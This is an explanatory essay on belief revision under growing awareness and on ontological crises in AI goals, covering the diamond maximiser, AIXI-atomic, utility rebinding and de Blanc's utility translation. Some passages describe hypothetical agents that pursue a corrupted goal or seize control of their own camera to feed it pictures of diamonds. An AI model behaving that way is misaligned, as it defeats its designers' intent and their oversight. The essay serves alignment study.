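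For expansion, the first axiom is unnecessary. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, credit the proof to Dominiak and Tserenjigmid. Roughly, an agent can compare two lotteries by comparing acts that yield them in all the old states and give the same results in the new ones, and awareness consistency already preserves its ranking of those acts. The axiom still matters elsewhere in economics, because economists who study games between players with limited awareness assume it implicitly, according to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025). Ma and Schipper tested it in an experiment in 2017 and could not reject it. But as Schipper (2025) acknowledges in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, their participants only became aware of extra outcomes in some lotteries, not of anything that might change their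 outlook on life. The axiom also covers only the value of old consequences, not how much the agent should want new ones.

The 2013 theorem assumed that every state the agent had considered possible would remain possible. Karni and colleagues drop that assumption, because a discovery can also refute old beliefs. They describe an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. Without it, the athlete is sure to compete again next year but not next month. With it, there seems to be an even chance of competing next month. The athlete then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, so taking it would rule out competing next month and might mean never competing again. One of the two old states has become impossible and a new one has appeared. The general version of the rule preserves ratios only among old states that remain possible. Here only one does, so the rule leaves the athlete's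 new credences entirely open.

### New ideas that bear on old questions

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that Reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one example, someone sees their partner entering their best friend's house when the partner is supposedly working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may have been planning a surprise party, which the observer had not considered. The observer now finds an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship. Similarly, once physicists became aware of special relativity, they had to reconsider whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed, a question they could already ask. In both cases, a new possibility favours one old proposition over another.

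Refinement can have the same effect. Someone going to a foreign-language film thinks a thriller and a comedy equally likely, then realises that the language could be easy or hard to follow. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, which suggests easy language, and the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose the filmgoer's credence in easy language is 0.8, and the probability of a thriller is 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. The credence in a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, up from 0.5, although the filmgoer has learned nothing new about the cinema.

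A defender of the rule could say that the filmgoer had been reasoning carelessly and should have expected a thriller from the start. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the filmgoer had most of what the inference needed but lacked a link, which awareness of language levels provided. Another defence is that "the speed of light is constant" expresses a different proposition once relativity is considered, so the rule does not apply to it. That would save the rule, but the rule would then apply to very few real cases. Mahtani makes much the same point.

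A third defence divides the change into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibility, keeping the ratios between its existing credences, and then revises its credences in light of that possibility. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing motivates the second step, because the agent receives no new information at that point. Karni and colleagues think the number of steps is partly an empirical matter. An athlete who has understood that the drug might end a career, but not yet that it rules out competing next month, might still take it. An experimenter could ask for the athlete's betting odds straight after the discovery and again later, to see whether the athlete rules out the old states immediately.

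Schipper notes that economists also use Reverse Bayesianism to hold information fixed while they study the effect of awareness. Much of the disagreement over the rule disappears if it is treated as a modelling assumption of this kind and not as a norm. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, for example, a principal offers contracts to an agent whose costs it does not know, and may become aware of types of agent it had not considered. The principal keeps the ratios between its old probabilities for the types it cannot rule out. Reverse Bayesianism leaves open how much probability the new types get. A further condition, called wariness, makes the principal give some probability to at least some of them, which narrows the choice but does not settle it.

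As a norm, Steele and Stefánsson would keep only a restricted version, in which the ratio between *A* and *B* should survive if the growth in awareness is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison. Mahtani quotes an exact condition from their 2019 manuscript. Let *N* be the proposition that at least one of the new propositions is true. The growth is irrelevant if *A* and *B* are both incompatible with *N*, or if

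$$\frac{P^+(A\mid N)}{P^+(B\mid N)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} .$$

The restricted rule works for Jan, because liberals and conservatives are both incompatible with leftists. It also correctly exempts the speed of light example, since relativity implies one of the two answers. But in the cinema example, *N* is "the language is easy or hard", which is certain. Conditioning on it changes nothing, so the rule's condition is met only if the ratio has stayed the same. For refinements of this kind, the restricted rule therefore applies exactly when the agent has already complied with it.

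They also considered falling back on a weaker principle, that the agent's credences conditional on the old range of possibilities should stay fixed. Under refinement, the old range still covers every possibility, so the principle amounts to Reverse Bayesianism and fails in the cinema example. The principle is more plausible under expansion, and they leave open whether a rational agent could violate it there.

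Pettigrew has a counterexample that doesn't depend on an evidential link. Someone with no information about Jan assigns credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. With four positions and still no information, this person might reasonably assign 1/4 to each, which raises the credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. The argument relies on the idea that ignorance calls for equal credences, which makes it less persuasive than the cinema example. By the same reasoning, distinguishing ten kinds of liberal could raise the credence to 10/12.

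Schipper shows that even a little self-doubt can make an agent appear to break the rule. Suppose an agent has 99% confidence in a prior that gives some proposition a probability of 1/2, and 1% in another that gives it 2/3. The agent always acts on the prior it trusts most, so its credence is 1/2. It then becomes aware of a second proposition, which splits the old possibilities. Reverse Bayesianism allows many ways of dividing them, so the agent might spread its 99% evenly over 100 refined versions of the first prior, at 0.99% each, and keep the whole 1% on a single refined version of the second. It now trusts that version most, so its credence jumps to 2/3, although it has preserved every ratio within each prior and its total confidence in each. The jump depends on acting on one prior at a time, since an agent that averaged its priors would have a credence of about 0.502 both before and after.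 Schipper suggests that this kind of jump may suit discoveries that shake a person's confidence in their old beliefs, and still expects Reverse Bayesianism's best years in economics to be ahead.

### The other tenant and the other side of the coin

Mahtani's counterexamples are a more serious problem, because they suggest that no rule about old credences could be enough. A guest is staying in a flat where Bob, a tenant, lives with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and has a credence of 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, the guest's credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. The guest then realizes that there may be another tenant.

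The guest had equal credence in "Bob" and "a tenant", so Reverse Bayesianism requires the two credences to stay equal. But once the guest realizes that another tenant might be singing, "a tenant" covers more than "Bob", and the credences can stay equal only if the guest gives the other tenant a credence of zero.

Restricting the rule to propositions that exclude each other does not help. The landlord and "a tenant" exclude each other and together still cover every case, so both must stay at 0.5. The landlord and Bob also exclude each other, so Bob must match the landlord at 0.5, which again leaves nothing for the other tenant.

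The rule restricted to evidentially irrelevant growth does better. If someone else is singing, it is neither the landlord nor Bob, so the ratio between those two must stay the same, while the ratio between the landlord and "a tenant" may change. The guest might then assign 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant. It seems right for the second ratio to change, since the singer is more likely to be a tenant if the flat has more of them.

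In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They have a credence of 0.5 in heads, in tails and in the lion. They then learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The old credences have the same structure as in the first case, with heads replacing the landlord, the lion replacing Bob and tails replacing "a tenant", so the restricted rule preserves the ratio between heads and the lion. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads therefore falls to 0.4, which is absurd for a fair coin. The sensible response is to keep heads at 0.5 and take the probability for Stonehenge entirely from the lion.

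| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| The flat, afterwards | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The coin, afterwards | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Steele and Stefánsson did not design their restriction for cases like these, which refine one pair of propositions and expand another. Mahtani replies that such cases are extremely common, because people often know only one way something could be true before they discover others. Since the starting credences match, a rule that used only those credences would have to give the same answer in both cases.

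Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* considers a guest who suddenly learns that a flat has another tenant. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal accommodation would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so Mahtani argues that the difference must come from dispositional attitudes, which they already had without being conscious of them. If those attitudes were credences, ordinary conditionalization can explain much of what looks like awareness growth. For instance, the tone of someone's singing might both remind the guest that there could be other tenants and count as evidence for one. Mahtani does not extend this account to radically new concepts, where it is hard to believe that the agent already had any attitude. For example, a nineteenth-century physicist presumably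 had no unconscious credence in quantum field theory.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that the cases combine two stages. The agent must first revise its awareness, which includes deciding which new propositions correspond to which old ones. Only then can it extend its beliefs, and Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for this second stage. In the flat example, the guest might match the old second possibility to "Bob is singing". In the coin example, the possibility in the same position would correspond to "the coin lands tails". After the agent makes that choice, preserving ratios gives the sensible answer in each case.

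Roussos's first stage involves no credences, unlike the two-step defence that Steele and Stefánsson reject, in which the agent assigns credences and then changes them again for no clear reason. His model leaves open how an agent should match old propositions with new ones, but he proposes that it do so conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of its possibilities that the discovery does not affect. He spells this out only for a special case. Roussos can therefore keep the ratio rule, but he has to accept Mahtani's main point, because the matching depends on something that the old credences do not contain, such as the knowledge that coins have two sides whatever the engraving.

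Pettigrew applies six arguments for conditionalization to awareness growth. All six support the same rule when an agent gains evidence, but they support three different rules when its awareness grows. Anything Goes imposes no constraints, the Weak Reflection Principle imposes modest ones, and Conservatism imposes constraints that Pettigrew finds implausibly strict. Some of the arguments concern plans that specify new credences for each thing the agent might learn, and nobody can make such a plan for a proposition they have never thought of. They may still be able to foresee that something new will occur to them. Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality places surprisingly strict constraints on how people can expect to respond to awareness growth they anticipate, but hardly any on how they actually respond.

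### "Something else"

An agent that expects surprises could set aside some probability for them. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists' lists of hypotheses should include a catch-all, a proposition meaning roughly "none of the above". Expansion then becomes a kind of refinement, because the agent splits each new possibility off from the catch-all.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all awareness growth works this way. Suppose that someone receives a wrapped book and has a credence of 0.5 that it is a novel, 0.3 that it is poetry and 0.2 that it is something else. This person has never heard of short stories. On learning of them, they might split the last 0.2 into 0.15 for short stories and 0.05 for something else again. The novel and the poetry keep the credences they had, and not just the ratio between them. In the earlier table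 for Jan, every option had to give up some probability to the leftists because the friend had kept none in reserve.

On this refinement view, awareness growth means getting better at making distinctions. De Canson can therefore keep what she calls orthodox Bayesianism, in which credences obey the laws of probability, agents learn by conditionalization, and the set of all possibilities represents what is necessarily true. The set cannot expand, because what is necessarily true does not change when someone has a new idea.

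Many philosophers think catch-alls are too obscure for this job. Wesley Salmon wrote of their "utter intractability", because it is hard to say how well the evidence fits a theory that nobody has formulated. Steele and Stefánsson add that "none of the above" makes sense only against a complete set of possibilities, which an agent with limited awareness has no access to. They accept that an agent may entertain a catch-all, but they do not accept that rationality requires it.

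de Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to spell out its content. If the giver of the book loves experimental literature, "neither a novel nor poetry" may be the likeliest option. A physicist impressed by how many successful theories have later collapsed may be confident that the truth is something no one has yet proposed. Conversely, knowing exactly what novels and poems are may give no clue as to which is in the parcel. And someone without training in physics can have a credence in supersymmetry while understanding it no better than "some other theory".

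She also denies that catch-alls are a special device for coping with future discoveries. Anyone who has a credence in a proposition should also have one in its negation, so a person who thinks the book might be a novel or poetry must already have a credence that it is neither. That catch-all is an ordinary negation, like "it will not rain". A model by Karni and Vierø (2016) is a counterpart in economics. Its agents have beliefs about how likely they are to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and even assign utility to such consequences, which may not exist.

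The replies convincingly rebut the claim that catch-alls are always intractable, but they do not provide a method for choosing the 0.2 or for dividing it when short stories turn up. De Canson asks how to represent awareness growth, which she treats as prior to the question of what norms govern it. The refinement view does not answer the cinema counterexample. The filmgoer only splits old possibilities and receives no evidence, but still has a good reason to change the credence in a thriller, which conditionalization does not allow.

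The view also has trouble with an agent that gives no credence to possibilities outside its list because it is certain the list is complete. Someone convinced that every book must be either a novel or poetry has no credence in other kinds of book to split when they hear of short stories. De Canson classifies this as a failure of logical omniscience, the ideal of recognising every necessary truth and every logical relation between propositions. The person has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one, and orthodox Bayesianism already had difficulty with agents who make such mistakes. That difficulty applies from the start to an agent too small to work out all the consequences of its own beliefs.

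## What happens to a goal when its categories change

When the person with the wrapped book first hears of short stories, they have to decide how likely the book is to contain some and how much they would like to receive them. Their old preferences about novels, poetry and "something else" may not settle the second question.

In the severe form of this problem, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis, the new model no longer contains the states and objects that the utility function refers to. The agent then cannot compare plans until it has a new utility function.

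In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model contains everyday objects that obey high-school physics, and its goal refers to those objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, but the new model supplies something else, so the program crashes.

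When an agent crashes, its owner at least knows that something is wrong. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser, the best-known thought experiment on the subject, the agent keeps working but no longer pursues what its designers wanted.

### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, a page on a website about AI alignment, poses the problem of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given practically unlimited computing power. The page uses this simple goal to show that giving a machine a goal is difficult even without the complexity of human values. In the easiest version, the program runs on a computer outside the physics of its universe, so it does not have to reason about itself.

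AIXI cannot have this goal, because its hypotheses are programs that predict sensory data, and nothing indicates where in such a program the diamonds are. Yudkowsky therefore defines a restricted agent, AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes made of indivisible atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. Each carbon atom in a simulation is an object labelled 6, with a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the objects labelled 6 that are bound to exactly four others labelled 6. AIXI-atomic also knows how to convert the simulated light that reaches its camera into the data the camera would send.

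The goal is well defined in every universe that AIXI-atomic can consider, but the real universe is not one of them. Eventually AIXI-atomic sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person would conclude from these results that carbon atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic cannot, because none of its hypotheses contains anything smaller than an atom. However, a universe of indivisible atoms can contain a computer that simulates nuclear physics. The simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is now that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the camera detects.

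Although the hypothesis sounds absurd, the guarantee of bounded loss still holds, so AIXI-atomic can eventually predict experiments as well as a physicist who knows the true laws. Its mistake affects only its goal. According to the hypothesis, the diamonds in a jeweller's window are patterns in the giant computer's memory and contain no objects labelled 6. The only diamonds that count are outside the simulation, so AIXI-atomic chooses the actions it expects to produce the most diamond there. Yudkowsky considers it unclear what those actions would be, but they need not include making any diamonds in our world.

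### Disbelief and indifference

AIXI-atomic gives zero probability to universes made of quarks. Yudkowsky points out that it would behave in exactly the same way if it believed in such universes but did not care what happened in them. To see why, we can split the expected utility of an act *a* into two sums:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{w\ \text{atomic}}P(w)\,U(a,w)\;+\;\sum_{w\ \text{quark}}P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

If quark universes have zero probability, the second sum is zero for every act. If they have positive probability but the utility function assigns the same number *c* to everything that could happen in them, the second sum is *c* times their total probability. This is also the same for every act, provided the agent's choice of act doesn't change that probability. In both cases only the first sum affects the agent's choice.

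| | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds made if the universe consists of indivisible atoms | 8 | 5 |
| Diamonds made if it consists of quarks | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected utility for an agent certain of indivisible atoms | 8 | 5 |
| Expected utility for an agent 99.9% sure of quarks but indifferent to what happens in quark universes (*c* = 0) | 0.008 | 0.005 |

Both agents choose act A and give up an almost certain million diamonds. Adding quark universes to AIXI-atomic's hypotheses is therefore not enough to repair it, because the utility function also has to count something in those universes.

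Yudkowsky uses the term "utility rebinding problem" for the question of how an agent should reconnect its goal to the world when its categories change. After learning nuclear physics, an agent with common sense would redefine "carbon atom" as a nucleus with six protons, and a bond between atoms as a sharing of electrons. Its utility function could then evaluate the newly discovered universe. A designer who already knows nuclear physics can write this definition by hand, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be something beneath them. The agent therefore needs a rule it can apply to discoveries nobody has made yet. Yudkowsky had no candidate for such a rule, and de Blanc's method of translating utility functions works only for small models of a particular kind.

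The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has objected that an agent whose prior and utility function share one ontology can never abandon it. Such an agent either becomes more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, models new observations in the old terms. Its utility function still applies unchanged, though perhaps not to what its designers had in mind. AIXI-atomic is exactly this kind of agent. It never changes its ontology, so it never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, and only its designers have a problem. A crisis requires an agent that switches models, as an agent like Emmy must.

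Christiano also thinks it unlikely that people will build an agent by writing a prior and a utility function in the same ontology. A more realistic agent would constantly have to extend its values to unfamiliar cases, and if it did this well before a crisis, it would very probably do so during one. This is a good reason not to treat AIXI-atomic as a forecast, but it is reassuring only to the extent that a change of ontology resembles the earlier cases. An agent deciding whether an oddly coloured stone is a diamond can still use its old categories, but it may no longer have them once its ontology has been replaced.

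### One value for carbon, many for its isotopes

If the diamond-maker accepts nuclear physics and identifies carbon with nuclei that have six protons, it still has to decide whether carbon-14 counts toward its goal. This is a refinement, the mildest kind of ontology change, and Richard Jeffrey's decision theory lets us calculate how far the old goal determines the answer.

Jeffrey published the theory in 1965 as an alternative to that of Leonard Savage, which is standard in economics. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* compares the two. Savage keeps acts separate from states of the world, and requires an agent to rank every conceivable way of attaching consequences to states, including an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains. Jeffrey uses a single collection of propositions, some of which are about the agent's own actions. The agent needs a value only for those it considers possible,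 and these can be as coarse or as detailed as it likes. If *X* and *Y* cannot both be true, their values must satisfy

$$U(X\text{ or }Y)=\frac{P(X)\,U(X)+P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X)+P(Y)} .$$

The value of a category is therefore the average of the values of its parts, weighted by how likely each part is.

Suppose that each atom of carbon in a diamond was worth 10 to the agent. It now learns that such an atom has a 0.99 chance of being carbon-12 and a 0.01 chance of being carbon-14. (These weights are invented. In nature, only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14.) If carbon as a whole is still worth 10, then

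$$0.99\,U(\text{carbon-12})+0.01\,U(\text{carbon-14})=10 .$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions, including these:

| | Carbon-12 | Carbon-14 | Ordinary carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both isotopes count equally | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only carbon-12 counts | 10.101 | 0 | 10 |
| Only carbon-14 counts | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |

All three solutions give ordinary carbon the same value, so they lead to the same choices as long as every option contains the usual mixture. They can lead to different choices when the mixture varies. Suppose the agent can make a diamond either from 100 ordinary atoms or from 105 atoms of a stock that is 10% carbon-14. It would have chosen the 105 atoms before it knew about isotopes, and it still will if both isotopes count equally. If only carbon-12 counts, the 100 ordinary atoms are worth 1,000 and the 105 others about 955, so it will choose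 the ordinary atoms instead.

The rarer a new category is, the less the old value constrains its value. If carbon-14 makes up one part in a trillion of carbon, a change of a thousandth in the value of carbon-12 could be offset by a change of a billion in the value of carbon-14. An agent that can manufacture isotopes could make carbon-14 common, and its old goal would give it almost no guidance on whether to do so.

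Even the equation may assume too much, because Jeffrey's formula relates values that an agent holds at one time and does not require carbon to be worth as much after the discovery as before. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, derives rules for revising utilities as well as probabilities. The rule for utilities covers only outcomes that the change leaves intact. The agent may multiply the utilities of these outcomes by one positive number and add a constant to each. For example, the walker with the umbrella could replace utilities of 10, 5 and 0 with 30, 20 and 10, and would still make the same choices among the old acts.

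When carbon splits into isotopes, this rule preserves the agent's relative preferences among unaffected outcomes but does not constrain the values of the isotopes. Requiring a coarse outcome to be worth the average of its parts, even before the agent knows about the parts, takes an additional assumption, which Dietrich calls classical. It is hard to see how an agent could satisfy this assumption, since the agent would have to value carbon as if it already knew about isotopes.

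### Savage's small worlds

Savage worried about a similar problem in 1954. He called a decision problem that makes only some of the distinctions that matter a small world, and one that makes all of them the grand world. According to *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), he asked how detailed a model needs to be, and whether taking more into account could change which act is best. His answer was an ideal in which everything the model leaves out is already implicit, so making it explicit never changes the decision.

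In the carbon example, this would mean that the original 10 was already the average of two values the agent held implicitly. An agent that really has such values can use any level of detail and get the same answer. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, considers this desirable, because people can describe the same problem in many reasonable ways and the solution should not depend on which they choose. But the diamond-maker needs to get values for the parts from a value for the whole, and averaging only works in the other direction.

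Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. In Binmore's reading, the theory assumes that an agent has already considered everything it might learn and adjusted its judgements until they were consistent. Nobody can do this for scientific discoveries, because nobody can guess what states future theories will describe. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, likewise says that Savage's theory does not cover problems whose list of states may be incomplete.

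*Defeasible Decisions* instead lets further thought reverse a decision, and has the agent enlarge its model as it goes. An opponent could object that the agent would accept one bet before thinking further and another afterwards, and that the two together are sure to lose money. The reply is that an agent already committed to the first bet would not take the second. This approach allows the diamond-maker to change its mind about the 105 atoms, but does not specify when it should.

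Arbital settles whether carbon-14 counts as carbon by defining carbon as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. Whoever wrote that definition knew about neutrons and decided that they should make no difference. Yudkowsky compares this decision to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still have to decide how much to care about it. A rule that redefined "person" in terms of parts of the brain would settle the matter without anyone having considered it. Yudkowsky therefore suggests separating the task of finding clear cases, such as carbon-12, from the task of recognising unclear ones and asking someone about them.

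Quantities can split in the same way as substances. In Newton's physics everyone's clocks agree, so an agent that wants happiness to last as long as possible has only one kind of time to measure it in. In relativity, a clock moving at 87% of the speed of light runs at about half the rate of clocks on the ground. If the agent measures happiness by clocks on the ground, it can make an hour of happiness last about two hours by putting the happy person on a spaceship at that speed. If it uses the person's own clock, the spaceship makes no difference. The two measures agree almost perfectly at ordinary speeds, so nothing in the agent's past would show which one it had cared about.

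A new ontology can also introduce things that the agent could not have cared about before. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) discusses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in its own branch of the universe. Some of its defenders argue that a rational agent should maximise the average payoff across branches, weighted by the usual quantum probabilities. Price objects that an agent might have preferences about the whole set of branches, and that some such preferences look reasonable. For instance, a diamond-maker might want every branch to contain at least one diamond, a goal it could not have stated when it believed in a single history.

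### Goals that might survive the change

AIXI avoids this problem because its goal refers only to its rewards. De Blanc treats the set of possible percepts, or sensory inputs, as the one part of an agent's ontology that never changes, so a goal about percepts would never need translating. But an agent that wanted its camera to show diamonds could take control of the camera and feed it pictures of diamonds. An embedded agent's set of possible percepts may also change. De Blanc assumes that the agent's body fixes its inputs and outputs, and leaves open what should happen when someone replaces its sensors. If Emmy exchanged her camera for one that detects infrared light, a goal about the old images would need translating too.

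The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. Yudkowsky prefers this to having the agent maximise a weighted mixture of all the interpretations, as if one of them were true and it did not know which. Asking would probably work well for carbon-14, because the agent can describe the new distinction and a person can answer. But "programmer" is also a category in the agent's model. If the agent thinks of programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and then finds only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask.

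In practice, people have often dealt with the problem by hand. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, noted that programmers could still avoid it because they controlled how their systems represented the world. That requires them to predict what a system will learn. Pärnpuu gives the example of a gene-analysis program that discovers more fundamental parts of genes, unknown to its makers.

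Perhaps the goal should not depend on physics. Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that much of the trouble comes from treating utility as a function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. If utility is defined that way, an agent that cares about beauty needs a beauty detector that works on quarks, and would need another if physicists replaced quarks with something else. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can assign a value directly to "there is a diamond on the table". It infers both tables and quarks from its experience, so neither has a special status, and the theory does not require that complete descriptions of the world exist. An agent with such values could learn nuclear physics and still want diamonds.

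In a review of Demski's essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the problem is real but thought Jeffrey's theory offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how their values change as it makes observations. The carbon example points to another limit. If the agent keeps its value for diamonds in general, it will choose as before among the options it already had. But an agent that wants as much diamond as possible will look for new options, and its value for diamonds in general does not determine how to rank a diamond made of carbon-14.

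High-level categories can change as well. Yudkowsky expects any realistic diamond maximiser to use a multi-level model, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft, atoms when it does chemistry and nuclei when it builds a reactor. Such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics, much as someone watching the Game of Life can form the concept of a glider without learning a new law. Its goal would have to survive that change too. Yudkowsky knew of no proposal for doing probability theory with multi-level models, even with unlimited computing power.

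A reader of *ontological crisis in humans* suggested keeping the old categories as a way to measure the world. A physical process involving the senses and the brain turns the world into a person's picture of it, and the person then judges the picture. Together, these steps form a rule that assigns a value to the world, and new physics only reveals how that rule already worked. This gives the agent a well-defined goal in any ontology that can describe the process, but it also preserves the errors of the old picture. A piece of glass that the person cannot tell from a diamond would count as a diamond, and an agent that could interfere with the process would have the same incentive to do so as one that wants pictures of diamonds.

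### Ontological crises in people

Wei Dai mainly asks whether people have ontological crises too, and whether anyone has ever resolved one. In everyday life, people sort the world into themselves, other people and what Dai calls dumb matter. In this model, pain is a property of a person, and being selfish means treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. A list of particles and their positions has no such labels, so an AI that modelled the world as such a list would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

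Dai thinks that people who learn physics keep their old ontology and goals rather than translating their values into the terms of physics. They use formulas from physics only where these improve their predictions. This is clever, because they never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. But it may not work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds without clear boundaries, since the category of a person would no longer fit.

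A believer's loss of faith is a common example of a human ontological crisis. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who stops believing in God but still wants to help the poor, and finds a new basis for doing so in a theory of the common good. Dai doubts that this is a severe case, because an ontology without gods is the old one with the number of gods set to zero. A reader replied that even a change this small could transform someone's goals. If a person had cared about God's displeasure above everything else, their other concerns, which had hardly affected their decisions, would now be all that mattered. Perhaps few believers have such strict priorities, but the reply shows that the size of a change in ontology does not determine its effect on a goal.

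Dai also considers that there may be no principled way to translate human values, since evolution built our models of the world without regard for physics, and that some despair might then be justified. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues against despair with an example about people who want the world to be warm for its own sake, then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth doesn't exist, and so neither does anything they wanted, or they could go on valuing warmth as something real that consists of moving particles. The essay recommends, as a default, that when something valuable turns out to consist of certain parts, its value should pass to those parts.

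The essay does not claim that logic requires this. Someone who no longer cares about warmth is consistent and has no wish to start caring again, and someone who now values the motion of particles is also consistent and has no wish to stop. A confused person could become either, so wanting to be consistent doesn't determine which to choose. The essay argues for the default by appealing to the intuitions that person has while still confused. A comment on Dai's post similarly describes the robot's problem as severely underdetermined, because many different goals would lead it to collect coins in its owner's house.

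The default is also hard to apply when a category splits. If people had used "warmth" for both fireplaces and chili peppers, they would have to decide whether to value both or rethink one of them. A third difficulty comes from false theories. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that they valued this fluid. On learning that caloric does not exist, they could look for whatever resembles it most, which might be electricity. Arbital finds it more appealing for them to return to the feelings about warmth they had before adopting the theory, and to connect those with the motion of particles. AIXI-atomic could not do the same, because its utility function is its only statement of its goal, and only its designers know what they wanted before they wrote that function.

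## Translating a utility function from an old model to a new one

An agent that changes its model may have only its utility function, the old model and the new model to work with. In 2011, de Blanc proposed a method for translating a utility function using only these three, and tried it on an example small enough to check by hand.

### Finite state models

The method applies to what de Blanc calls finite state models. Such a model has a finite set of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model enters a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the new state. Either may involve chance.

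A transition matrix for each action and a single output matrix describe the model completely. Each column of *T<sup>x</sup>*, the transition matrix for action *x*, lists the probabilities of the next states from one current state. Each column of the output matrix *A* lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in one state.

In the example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left (L) or right (R), and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, in between, or at the right end. Nothing here depends on chance, so each column of a matrix contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. In the old model, the 1 is in these rows:

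| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>L</sup> (row = cell after a step left) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>R</sup> (row = cell after a step right) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| *A*<sub>0</sub> (row 1 = left end, 2 = in between, 3 = right end) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For instance, the second column of *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>R</sup> has its 1 in the third row because a step right from the second cell leads to the third cell. The second and third columns of *A*<sub>0</sub> are the same because those two cells look alike.

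The agent wants to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four cells are (0, 0, 0, 1). It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The new matrices continue the same pattern:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>L</sup> | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>R</sup> | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| *A*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

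Most people would expect the agent to go to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc accepts that it might conceivably stop one cell short, but finds any other answer counterintuitive.

### From new states back to old ones

The old utility function accepts only old states, so the agent evaluates a new state by converting it into old ones. The conversion is a stochastic function φ, which gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The new utility of a state *s*′ is then an average of old utilities,

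$$U_1(s')=\sum_{s}U_0(s)\,\phi(s\mid s'),$$

which mathematicians call *U* composed with φ. Once the agent has φ, translating any goal is simple arithmetic. The difficulty is to find φ, and de Blanc sets three requirements for it:

- φ should depend only on the structure of the two models. The names of the states should make no difference.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure under different names, φ should match each state with its counterpart.
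- If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly such a matching.

An agent would have no need to change models if the new one had the same structure as the old, so the second requirement matters mainly as a special case of the third. De Blanc considers the third relevant because two models of the same reality should both resemble it, and therefore each other. That assumption is fair for two models of a corridor, but much weaker when one model contains indivisible atoms and the other quantum fields.

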